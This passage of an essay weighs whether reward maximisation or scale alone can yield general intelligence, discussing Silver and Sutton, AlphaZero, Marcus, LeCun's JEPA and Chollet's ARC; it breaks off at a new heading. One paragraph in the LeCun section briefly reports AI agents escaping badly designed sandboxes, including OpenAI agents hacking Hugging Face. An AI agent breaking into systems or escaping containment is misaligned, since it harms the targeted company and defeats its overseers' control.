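Unlike AIXI, this agent has limited memory and computing power, and the world keeps changing while it decides what to do. If an animal takes too long to decide whether to run from a lion, the lion attacks. A person can also provide the reward, for example through a thumbs-up or a survey, so it can represent goals that nobody knows how to define. A single number cannot express every possible goal, but the argument only requires that it can express many.

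### How one goal could require many abilities

Suppose a squirrel is rewarded for avoiding hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, pick them up, decide where to bury them and remember the places. It also has to mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are, which takes some social intelligence. On this account, the squirrel needs no separate goal of having a good memory, because a good memory gets it more food.

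The paper's second example is a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness, perhaps as judged by a person who occasionally inspects the kitchen. The robot must recognise plates even when they are dirty, damaged or half hidden by other plates. It would also benefit from understanding language, so that it could predict messes from the household's conversation, and from social skills, so that it could persuade the children to make less mess.

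The third example in "Reward is Enough" has a deliberately silly reward of +1 for every round pebble collected. An agent can pick up a few pebbles by walking along a beach. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, quarry stone and shape new pebbles, invent better tools, or build a corporation. "Reward is Enough" uses this example to argue that the choice of reward may hardly matter. A squirrel that maximised its lifespan or minimised its pain, for instance, would still need to see, climb and handle objects.

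"Reward is enough" argues that earning the highest reward in a rich environment takes many abilities, so any behaviour that earns it must show them. This is close to being true by definition, but real learners fall short of the highest reward. A robot rewarded for collecting pebbles that settles for filling a bucket at the beach will not learn to run a company, even if a company would collect more. Squirrels live in the same natural world as people and survive without language. A defender of the paper can reply that a squirrel's brain has limited capacity, and that different bodies, rewards and habitats produce different kinds of intelligence, such as echolocation in bats. That reply is reasonable, but it means the hypothesis cannot predict how many abilities a particular learner will acquire.

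"Reward is Enough" then turns to abilities that seem harder to explain, including perception. It argues that reward covers parts of perception that training on labelled photographs leaves out. For example, mistaking a crocodile for a log is worse for an animal that is swimming than for one that is walking. Turning to look for a predator takes time and energy. Feeling for something in a pocket is both an action and a way of perceiving.

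On social intelligence, "Reward is enough" contrasts maximising reward with playing a game-theoretic equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose at random. But against an opponent who always plays rock, an agent that maximises reward would learn to play paper every time.

Language similarly helps an agent gain reward. An agent that understands a warning can avoid harm, and one that can say "fetch" can get a dog to bring it something. Longer conversations let an agent negotiate for food or learn how to grow it. Generalisation helps because a fruit-eating animal may come across a new tree every day. Imitation, in the paper's broad sense, includes a baby working out how its mother's movements correspond to its own, and a person getting the idea of a bridge from a log that has fallen across a stream.

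Innate knowledge is a partial exception. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it can learn about lions. Evolution supplies such knowledge in animals, and a designer would have to supply it in machines. "Reward is enough" predicts that learned knowledge will matter more in richer environments and longer lives, because no one can prepare an agent for every possible life. A child born in the Arctic needs to know about ice and polar bears, and a child born in Africa may need to know about savannah and lions.

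"Reward is enough" takes general intelligence as its final case. It argues that even an artificial agent rewarded only for keeping its battery charged might have to achieve many different smaller goals in a world as varied as ours.

### Whether any behaviour can be made to fit

The argument risks being circular, because someone can pick a reward after the fact to fit almost any behaviour. A trainer who wants grammatical sentences, for example, can reward grammatical sentences. Silver and his co-authors acknowledge this and make a much stronger claim, that abilities will arise from ordinary rewards that no one designed to produce them.

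*Building artificial intelligence* (2021), an article on the technology site TechTalks, called the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that it was backed by no specific evidence, only repeated assertions that known solutions are consistent with reward. This is a fair criticism of the squirrel example, which is a story rather than an experiment. But researchers can test the stronger claim by giving a learner a simple reward that makes no reference to some ability and seeing whether the ability appears.

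### AlphaZero

The paper's main example of such a test is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. On each turn it searched through possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who would win. Training then brought the network's suggestions closer to the moves the search had favoured, and its estimates closer to the actual results, which made later searches stronger.

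Go researchers had previously split the game into parts, such as openings, local patterns of stones, tactics and endgames, and had set a different objective for each. AlphaZero learned only from the result of the game. It still discovered new openings, played safe when it was ahead, and learned to balance territory against influence, which earlier researchers had struggled to formalise. In chess, AlphaZero learned the value of mobile pieces and a safe king. Sutton, who plays chess, later told Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025) that he was impressed by how patiently AlphaZero gave up pieces for a better position.

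AlphaZero is good evidence that a simple reward can produce abilities the reward does not specify. But Go is much easier to learn from than the world. AlphaZero's search used the exact rules of the game, so it did not have to discover how its environment worked. It could easily play millions of games, and every game had a clear result. "Reward is enough" calls Go a simple environment. It also cites agents that learned to recognise objects and navigate by maximising their Atari scores, and robot arms that learned to adjust their grip because they earned reward for successful grasps. It acknowledges that all these tasks are far narrower than an animal's life.

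AlphaZero also had to train separately for each game. Patel passed on a question about this from Toby Ord, who wondered whether reward might carry so little information that a system can learn only one thing at a time. Sutton replied that the developers had never tried to make one agent for all the games. He said that a person lives in a single world that contains chess and Atari, and that an artificial agent could too.

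Sutton also conceded that researchers have no good methods for getting a learner to apply what it has learned in one situation to another, which good performance depends on. When a network does generalise well, he thinks it is because people kept adjusting it until it did. This is awkward for "Reward is enough" (2021), which argues that a learner must generalise to do well in a rich environment. If Sutton is right about current methods, a learner could spend a very long time in such an environment without learning to generalise well.

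### The conjecture about building general intelligence

The hypothesis concerns what a successful reward maximiser would be like, whatever its design. "Reward is enough" separately conjectures that powerful reinforcement learning agents could lead to AGI, which is a claim about how to build such a maximiser. The paper argues that a long-lived agent should learn by trial and error because no designer could foresee everything it will encounter.

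"Reward is enough" doesn't guarantee sample efficiency (learning from a reasonably small amount of experience), and it acknowledges that one could construct environments in which learning would fail. For example, if an agent gets a reward only after making 20 yes-or-no choices correctly, it will need about a million attempts, on average, to get the reward once by guessing. With 40 choices, it will need about a trillion. An agent that had to find the idea of a pebble company by chance would never do so.

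Does a single number therefore carry too little information to learn from? The authors answer that a good learner would use much more than the number. One way is to learn a value function, an estimate *V* of how much reward is still to come from a given situation. Temporal difference learning, a method Sutton developed, updates this estimate after every step:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + k\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

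The agent moves from situation *s* to situation *s′* and receives a reward *r*, and *k* sets how far the estimate shifts. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50 per cent, then takes a rook and raises the estimate to 70 per cent. It receives no reward yet, because the game isn't over. But with γ at 1 and *k* at 0.1, the program raises its estimate for the earlier position from 0.50 to 0.52, and its improved chances immediately reinforce the move that took the rook. Sutton gave Patel a similar explanation of how someone can spend ten years on a start-up that pays out only at the end. Each sign of progress makes success seem more likely, which rewards the steps that led to that progress.

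An agent can also use everything it observes to learn a model of what its actions will do. When Patel asked whether an agent could learn a whole job from reward alone, Sutton answered, "We don't just learn from the reward. We learn from all the data." He said reward is a small but crucial part of what such a model has to predict.

The claim is more plausible and less radical than the paper's title suggests, because it requires reward to be enough as a goal, not to be the learner's only source of information. An agent might mostly make predictions, as a language model does, as long as they help it choose actions that earn reward.

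### Which environment, and which reward?

Silver and his co-authors also expected readers to ask which environment would produce the most intelligence, but they did not name one. They wrote that a child's friends, teachers, toys and books will shape what it learns, but that a human brain develops sophisticated abilities in any culture. They were looking for a goal that could explain every form of intelligence, so the details of the environment mattered less to them.

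That answer is reasonable as far as the explanation goes, but poor for engineers, who have to choose an environment for their agent. Course slides from McGill University, also titled *Reward is Enough*, are more direct. They describe the paper as a thought experiment and give the natural world as an environment that is certainly rich enough. They say some simulated worlds might be too, but most of those used in reinforcement learning research are definitely not.

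The authors use the pebble example to answer the question of which reward to use. Nobody has to craft a special one, they argue, because even a trivial reward will require intelligence if the world is complex enough. This answer depends on the previous one, because the same reward would require very little intelligence in a bare room with ten pebbles on the floor.

The role of the environment also separates the claim from the formal measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter published in 2007. They score an agent π by adding up its performance in every computable environment μ:

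$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

$V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. A program that could only play chess would score low because it would fail in almost every other environment.

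Legg and Hutter's formula measures how intelligent an agent is, while "Reward is enough" is about how an agent might become intelligent. Both rely on reward, but Legg and Hutter get variety by summing over many environments, while Silver and his co-authors expect a single environment to provide it. Nobody can calculate the Legg-Hutter score exactly, because no program can find *K* for every environment. Silver and his co-authors present their version as the practical one, since an agent has to succeed only in the world it inhabits.

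### Why the authors reject learning from human data alone

"Reward Is Enough" conflicts with the scale claim when it discusses alternatives to reward. The paper says that prediction helps an agent understand its experience but gives it no way to choose what to do. It allows that supervised learning, which trains a system to reproduce the answers in its data, might in theory copy every human ability given enough human examples. But it argues that supervised learning cannot be enough for a general intelligence that must pursue non-human goals in non-human environments, and that it may also be limited to what people already do.

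"Reward is enough" makes a similar argument against offline learning, in which a system learns from a fixed collection of data and cannot act to get more. Even a large set of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a machine that harvests nuts. A system might generalise beyond its recordings, but in a complex world it will make mistakes, and a fixed collection gives it no way to test its ideas. An agent that can act will find and fill the most serious gaps in its knowledge.

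The McGill slides suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" may be a better title. This wording makes the conflict easier to see, because a base model has neither interaction nor goals in the paper's sense.

Defenders of scale can object that the squirrel example understates what human writing contains, including engineering textbooks and the history of many inventions. If Branwen is right that predicting what people write requires learning how they reason, a network might be able to apply that reasoning to problems nobody has written about. The 2021 paper is surely right that such generalisation is "inevitably" imperfect, but so is people's. The paper offers no measurement of how far learning from human data can go.

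### The "Era of Experience"

Silver and Sutton (2025) returned to the argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, after language models had become far more capable. They agreed that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities competently, but thought that imitation alone probably could not produce superhuman intelligence in many important fields.

One of Silver and Sutton's reasons was that the best human data was running out and progress from supervised learning had slowed. OpenAI's later figures on pretraining loss, which show no plateau, count against this, though loss is a narrower measure than the progress they had in mind. Their other reason was that existing human data, however plentiful, can't contain new theorems and technologies, because these lie beyond what people currently understand. They suggest that a system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have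 explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. People moved past such ideas by making hypotheses and running experiments, and a machine would have to do the same.

Silver and Sutton divide recent AI into periods. In the era of simulation, agents such as AlphaZero discovered knowledge for themselves but never progressed from games to open-ended real problems. In the era of human data, language models became very general but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. They expect agents that learn from experience to combine the strengths of both.

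Such agents would operate in a long stream of experience, whereas today's systems mostly handle short conversations. They would act in the world through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment, and they might plan in ways that don't resemble human thought. Their rewards would come from the consequences of their actions, and Silver and Sutton call such rewards grounded. If an expert reads a cake recipe and judges it good, the system learns only what the expert expects, but if someone bakes the cake and reports how it tastes, the system can learn that the expert was wrong.

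Silver and Sutton's "Welcome to the Era of Experience" also relaxes the idea of a single fixed reward from the 2021 paper "Reward is enough". A user might ask for help getting fitter, and a neural network would turn this request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The network would then adjust the reward over time according to the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton still think one simple reward might be enough to produce broad intelligence, but they argue that a useful assistant has to pursue whatever goals its users choose.

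Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then produced 100 million more through reinforcement learning, with a proof checker testing its work. This supports their view that experience can outweigh human data, but it doesn't show that a system can do without human data, because AlphaProof started with some. Mathematics also suits this method unusually well, since a computer can check a proof quickly. They acknowledge that learning from physical experience will be slower, and give the example of a new drug, which has to go through real trials.

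### Should learning start from a language model?

AlphaProof's history suggests a compromise in which a system learns first from people and then from experience. Patel raised this idea with Sutton in their interview. Patel suggested that a language model already has a rough idea of how to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes.

Sutton argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. In his view, an agent that predicts the result of its own action can check the prediction against what happens, but a model in conversation has nothing to check against because its training doesn't define the right thing to say. Patel suggested that the model's goal was to predict the next word. Sutton replied that this wasn't a real goal because it doesn't change the world.

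The complaint that language models lack goals is stronger against base models than against the systems that companies now sell. Patel pointed out that a model that had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said mathematics was a special case because it is largely computation, while an agent can learn about the physical world only by seeing what its actions do. Once reinforcement learning has given a model a goal, the complaint no longer applies, and the question is whether pretraining on human data is a bad way to begin.

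Sutton said that starting with human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that researchers become attached to this knowledge and are then overtaken by people whose methods scale better. His best example is AlphaZero, which surpassed the earlier AlphaGo without using human games. He thinks language models may be another case. They use enormous amounts of computation, as "The Bitter Lesson" recommends, but they also contain enormous amounts of human knowledge, and something that learns only from experience may eventually replace them. When Patel asked whether the lesson would still apply after AGI, Sutton described it as an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

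Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thought that they learn a great deal by imitation. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted the account of seal hunting but considered such learning "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". He said that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

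That position is surprising from a co-author of the 2021 paper, which calls imitation an important ability that can speed up learning of language and motor skills. The two views are compatible if agents discover imitation because it increases their reward, as the paper proposes. But the more an agent gains from copying others, the stranger it seems to train a machine without the largest record of human behaviour ever assembled.

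### Ineffable Intelligence

According to Fortune's (2026) report on his departure from DeepMind, Silver argued that reinforcement learning was the only way for AI to surpass human knowledge, and people often considered him one of the method's most dogmatic supporters. His company intends to build a "superlearner" that would discover everything through its own experience, from basic movement to major scientific ideas, without pretraining or imitating anyone. Huang and Lin, who work for Sequoia, one of the company's investors, describe the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. They imagine a machine that could work out the laws of physics from scratch.

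The company has hired people who have worked on parts of this problem. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* that Junhyuk Oh, who will lead its reinforcement learning, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. Wojciech Czarnecki, who will oversee its science team, studied how groups of agents learn to cooperate and compete. Both worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that reached the level of the best human players at the video game StarCraft II.

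Ineffable has not yet published a technical result. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, written after those hires, found no paper, demonstration or benchmark from the company. It gives a median forecast of November 2027 for the first such result, most likely in games or simulated environments.

A superlearner would test the 2021 conjecture much more directly than AlphaProof did, because it would start without human proofs. Some human knowledge could still enter through the environment, which Huang and Lin describe as "a world built to teach it", because someone has to decide what that world contains and which problems the agent meets first. Language is another difficulty, because in the 2021 account an agent learns to talk because talking influences others. A group of agents in a simulation might develop their own language, but they would have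 no reason to develop English.

Success in such a world would be strong evidence for the conjecture, but failure would be harder to interpret. Silver could blame the learning algorithm or conclude that the simulated world was not rich enough. "Reward is enough" (2021) allows either explanation because it specifies neither the algorithm nor how rich the environment must be.

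## The case that large networks lack necessary parts

Silver and Amodei disagree about what a machine should learn from, but both expect it to acquire the abilities it needs through a general learning method. Other researchers think something would still be missing. Gary Marcus argues that networks need explicit symbols and rules, and Yann LeCun argues that they need models of the physical world that they cannot learn from text. François Chollet thinks high scores are weak evidence of intelligence if a system got them by training on huge amounts of data. Iris van Rooij and her colleagues published a proof that learning from data to behave like a person would take an impossible amount of computation.

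### Marcus on unusual cases

Marcus's main complaint is that networks are unreliable. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), he described deep learning as a technique for recognising patterns and said it works best when mistakes do little harm, such as when a phone misses a few pictures in a search for rabbits. Mistakes in driving are more serious. Marcus described a Tesla in "Full Self Driving" mode that came across a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road. The car recognised neither the person, whom the sign partly hid, nor the sign, which was in an odd place, and the driver had to take over.

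Each such case is rare, but there are so many kinds that no training set will include them all. One vision system labelled an apple as an iPod because a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it was in front of the apple. When Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who had poured a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice, it continued the story with the person drinking the mixture and dying.

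Marcus thinks machines could handle unfamiliar cases better by manipulating symbols. A symbol is a pattern that stands for something, as the binary number 01000001 stands for the letter A in most computers. Symbols become powerful when a program applies general operations to them. The rule *x* = *y* + 2 gives 14 when *y* is 12, and works just as well for a number nobody has tried. Similarly, a word processor can copy any passage, however strange.

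A network that learns from examples may learn something narrower than the general rule. Marcus's 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* discusses a simple network trained to repeat binary numbers. If all its training examples are even, the last digit is always 0, so the network learns to put a 0 there and gets every odd number wrong. A program with the rule "output equals input" would repeat odd numbers correctly.

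Marcus also cited evidence from a harder task, a 2021 competition in NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. A program that used only symbolic methods outscored the best deep learning entries by three to one. Marcus suspected that deep learning did worse because the game generates a new dungeon every time, so players have to reason about objects and can't rely on familiar sequences of moves. But if NetHack is like the games in Sutton's history, the symbolic program's lead may have been only temporary, and one competition isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

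Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, argued that other techniques would have to supplement neural networks, not replace them. In his May 2022 essay, he called the use of massive data as a substitute for intelligence "Alt Intelligence." He agreed with Sutton that data had beaten hand-coded knowledge in most domains so far, but he called it "sheer inductive folly" to assume that this would continue for every problem. He also noted that almost all the world's software, including browsers and spreadsheets, still consists of rules that people wrote.

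Supporters of scale can reply that many of the failures Marcus described have gone away. Current models handle the grape juice example correctly, and image generators can now draw a red cube on top of a blue cube, which DALL-E 2 often got wrong in 2022. But Marcus expected models to fail on other unusual cases, so correcting the old failures doesn't refute him. A more informative test would be whether larger models make fewer mistakes on problems unlike anything in their training data.

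### Neurosymbolic AI

Marcus's preferred alternative is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes several ways to do this. A symbolic program can produce training problems with solutions that are easy to check, as in DeepMind's geometry program AlphaGeometry. A network can guide a symbolic search, as in AlphaGo, where it picked out promising moves in a game with about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. A language model can also translate a question into code, run the code and translate the result back into ordinary language.

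Symbols can greatly reduce the data a system needs. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher at MIT, built a system that answers questions about pictures, such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. It uses a network to recognise the objects and a symbolic program to reason about how they are arranged. She says a pure neural network would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy. Her system needs only a tenth as many for the same accuracy, and with about 7,000 it still reaches 92 per cent.

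That method works well because a person can easily define "behind". Everyday knowledge is much harder to write down. Since 1984 the Cyc project has collected more than 25 million statements of common sense, such as "people love their children" and "seeing someone you love makes you smile". A program can combine these to conclude that seeing your child will make you smile. But some people don't love their children, and even a loving parent doesn't always smile. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT who uses symbols when they help her robots, thinks trying to turn common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea".

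The term "neurosymbolic" is so broad that both sides can claim the same successes. Sutton counts search as a general method, so he sees game-playing programs such as AlphaGo as successes for scale. Marcus considers AlphaGo a hybrid because it searches a symbolic tree of moves. Belle and Marcus (2026) call the field a "broad church" in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*.

The same disagreement has arisen over Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software with a language model. After its source code leaked, Marcus pointed in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* to a 3,167-line component that relies heavily on if-then rules, with 486 branch points. He argued that Anthropic had turned to classical AI because language models are too erratic to trust with such work, and wrote that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling". A month later, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and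 500,000 lines of symbolic code in the program.

He is right that Claude Code is more than a language model. But its hand-written code is mostly scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way of working. The network has to supply most of the knowledge needed to design a user's program or find an unfamiliar bug. If developers put GPT-3 into the same scaffolding, it would accomplish very little. Coding agents can also work with far less code. In 2025, the team behind the coding benchmark SWE-bench released an agent with a core of about 100 lines. With the best models, it solved over 70 per cent of the problems in one version of the benchmark.

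Even that small agent can run programs and see whether they work, so it still fits Marcus's broad definition. On the forum Hacker News, one reader accused him of retreating from "LLMs are the wrong approach" to the much weaker claim that language models need to call other programs. Another correctly pointed out that Marcus had already called deep learning "one tool among many" in his 2018 paper. But if a language model that can run code counts as neurosymbolic, Marcus's claim is compatible with most of what supporters of scale now expect.

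Marcus also makes the stronger claim, in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, that AGI will require better ways of building world models, better reasoning about time and space, and a way to derive structured representations from raw data. He expects this to take at least a decade. Connecting a language model to a calculator provides none of these, so they would be a much better test of his disagreement with the claim that scale is enough.

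### LeCun on learning from text

LeCun also wants world models but rejects Marcus's proposal to build them with neurosymbolic methods, which he has called "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. One difficulty is that training improves a network through many slight adjustments, while a strict rule either applies or doesn't, so it often can't be adjusted slightly.

LeCun's objection to language models starts with their data. In July 2026, as Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports, he told an audience in Paris that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In earlier talks he gave a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second, the child's brain has received

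$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\times10^{6} \approx 1.2\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

of visual data. At about 4 bytes per token, the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 come to 6 × 10¹³ bytes, or half as much.

This comparison is of limited help because bytes don't measure useful information. An hour of looking at a bedroom wall produces gigabytes of data but teaches a child almost nothing, while a page of a physics textbook can teach a reader much more in a few kilobytes. Children born blind also grow up intelligent without visual data, though they learn about objects through touch and movement. LeCun's argument is stronger if it is about the kind of data rather than the amount, because people rarely write down what everyone can see, such as how a towel folds when someone picks it up by one corner.

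### How LeCun's architecture differs from predicting tokens

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that training a network to predict the next frame of a video, as a language model predicts the next token, works poorly. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the number of tokens is limited. For a small colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 levels of each primary colour, the number of possible pictures has more than 470,000 digits, so no network can list a probability for each one.

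Most of the detail in a video is also unpredictable. Someone watching the road from a moving car can predict roughly where a cyclist will be in one second but not how each leaf will have moved. A network that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on details like the leaves.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It has two main parts. An encoder *E* turns a piece of video into a list of numbers that describes it, called a representation. A predictor *P* takes the representation of the present and estimates the representation of what comes next. If *x* is the present video, *y* is what follows and *a* is an action taken in between, training reduces

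$$\lVert P(E(x), a) - E(y) \rVert^2$$

This is the squared distance between the predicted representation and the actual one. The network never has to generate the next frame. Because the encoder learns along with the predictor, it can omit the leaves from its description and keep the cyclist.

The encoder could also produce the same numbers for every video. The predictor would then always be right and the network would learn nothing, a failure known as collapse. Designers can prevent it in several ways, such as adding a penalty when the representations of different videos are too alike.

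LeCun compares this with the way scientists choose what to describe. With the gas law *PV* = *nRT*, they can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without knowing the position and speed of every molecule. He thinks finding such descriptions is fundamental to intelligence.

A model that takes account of actions can also plan. A robot can encode a picture of its goal, such as a cup on a shelf, then search for the series of actions whose predicted result is closest to that goal. LeCun calls this the equivalent of "System Two", psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus instead applied the term to classical symbolic AI.

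LeCun's former team at Meta tested this kind of planning with a model called V-JEPA 2. They first trained it on ordinary video, then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a version that predicts the effects of actions. According to the abstract in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that version could pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories, although the team had collected no training data from the robots there. This is good evidence that a model can learn about movement mostly by watching, but picking up and placing objects is a very small part of what a child can do.

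V-JEPA 2 is itself a large transformer, trained on over a million hours of video. LeCun objects to what language models learn from and what they predict, not to their size. De Freitas treated new kinds of data as part of scaling, so he might count a successful JEPA as support for scaling. LeCun would disagree, because he expects human-level machines to need several conceptual breakthroughs.

### Do language models already have world models?

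LeCun told Manyika that a pure language model produces one token after another without searching for an answer. He has also argued that its mistakes compound. He acknowledged that some systems generate many possible answers and choose the best, but he called this a very primitive kind of search and said such systems are no longer pure language models. He thinks machines should search among abstract representations, where they could compare plans without putting them into words.

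There is evidence that training on sequences can produce a simple world model. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello without showing it a board or telling it the rules. The network learned to make legal moves almost every time. The researchers could read the state of the board from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network's moves changed to match. Othello has only 64 squares and the list of moves determines the board, so learning about kitchens from text would be far harder. But the experiment refutes the claim that predicting the next item in a sequence can only teach a network which items tend to follow which.

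Software agents are a more practical challenge to LeCun. In October 2026 he said that a system acting in "the real world or the digital world" must be able to predict the consequences of its actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). That same month, Forlini (2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*) asked him about recent incidents in which AI agents had got out of control, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He blamed badly designed "sandboxes", the closed environments meant to contain such agents, and said the agents were doing what people had asked.

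He may be right about the sandboxes. But breaking into a company's computers usually takes many steps, and an attacker has to anticipate what each will do. The incident suggests that systems built on language models can already predict consequences quite well in the digital world. It provides much less evidence about the physical world, where LeCun's argument is more convincing.

### Driverless cars and robots

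LeCun's best evidence comes from machines that have to move. He pointed out in October 2026 that there are still no "fully autonomous level five self-driving cars", although a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. A level five car can drive itself anywhere a person could. Waymo's driverless taxis are level four, which means they operate only in certain areas and conditions.

Within those limits, robotaxis carry many people. Waymo ran commercial services in 13 metropolitan areas on 1 September 2026, according to Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (Carscoops, 2026) gives the company's own comparison with human drivers. In Los Angeles,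 crashes tripled as the fleet grew, but Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, found that the rate per mile fell and most crashes were minor.

In November, California regulators ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that the company paused freeway rides nationwide. Construction zones are a good example of the unusual cases that worried Marcus, because workers close lanes, move signs and direct traffic in ways that contradict the road markings. So Waymo's cars may be much safer than people on average and still do badly in situations that most people would handle easily.

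This record doesn't give either side much support. Waymo's cars use neural networks, but they also rely on laser sensors and detailed maps, so their success doesn't show that scale alone is enough. LeCun's comparison with a teenager leaves out the roughly sixteen years the teenager spent learning how the world works before the first driving lesson. He would reply that this is the knowledge he wants machines to have.

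Robots are further behind. Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, reports LeCun's remark that AI can prove mathematical theorems while robots struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. LeCun's company hasn't solved this problem yet. Quentin Garrido, one of its researchers, proposed in October 2026 that factory robots should combine a world model with a faster model that chooses movements. 김 (2026), in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*, reports that Garrido cited research in which robots succeeded at 70 per cent of their tasks, a rate that would be too low for a café worker.

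Supporters of scale reasonably argue that robots may be behind mainly because they have had less data. The internet contains trillions of words but very few recordings of the forces in a robot's fingers. Gato's results fit this explanation, since pretraining on other data greatly improved its performance on a new block-stacking task. LeCun's theory predicts that merely collecting more robot recordings will remain inefficient. A robot trained that way that could reliably tidy an unfamiliar house would be strong evidence against his theory.

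### Chollet on skill and intelligence

Chollet's criticism applies even to a machine that can do everything on LeCun's list. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. For example, a chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to learn draughts.

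He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". His full formula uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Leaving out the weights for different tasks and training sequences, its main idea is

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

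Generalisation difficulty is how much of a good solution the training examples leave the system to work out for itself. Priors are the useful information that the system had at the start, and experience is the useful information it received while learning. Suppose two systems become equally good at a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. If one needs 0.2 units of experience and the other needs 1.1, the first scores 2 and the second 0.5. (These numbers are invented, and nobody can calculate the real ones exactly.)

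Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to test this idea. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids. The second grid in each pair follows from the first by some rule, such as "keep only the largest shape" or "continue the line until it hits a wall". The solver has to work out the rule and draw the right grid for a new case. Chollet kept 200 of the original 1,000 puzzles secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

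The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge. They assume only ideas that people acquire very early in life, including objects, counting, simple geometry and the pursuit of goals, which limits the advantage of knowing more. Each puzzle also provides only a few examples to learn from. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small interactive games without instructions, so the player also has to work out the goal.

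Chollet has harshly criticized the industry's choices, saying that OpenAI "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

The simplest reply is that efficiency and ability differ. A machine that can do a surgeon's job is just as useful to patients even if it needed a thousand times more training than the surgeon. The definition of general intelligence most common in this debate concerns what a system can achieve, so inefficient learning is no obstacle in principle. Chollet would reply that new problems keep arising, and that a machine that needs a huge number of examples for each will always be behind.

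A second reply extends Amodei's comparison of pretraining with evolution. Pretraining is extremely inefficient, but a developer has to do it only once, and the resulting model may then learn new things quickly, as GPT-3 sometimes did from the examples in its prompt. Recent models also do well on ARC, which would have been surprising if scale could produce only memorised skills. But a high score isn't conclusive by Chollet's own standard, because developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, which makes the secret puzzles less new to the model than they look. Researchers can't judge how efficiently a model learned without knowing what was in its training data, which companies seldom disclose.

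### A proof that learning from people is intractable

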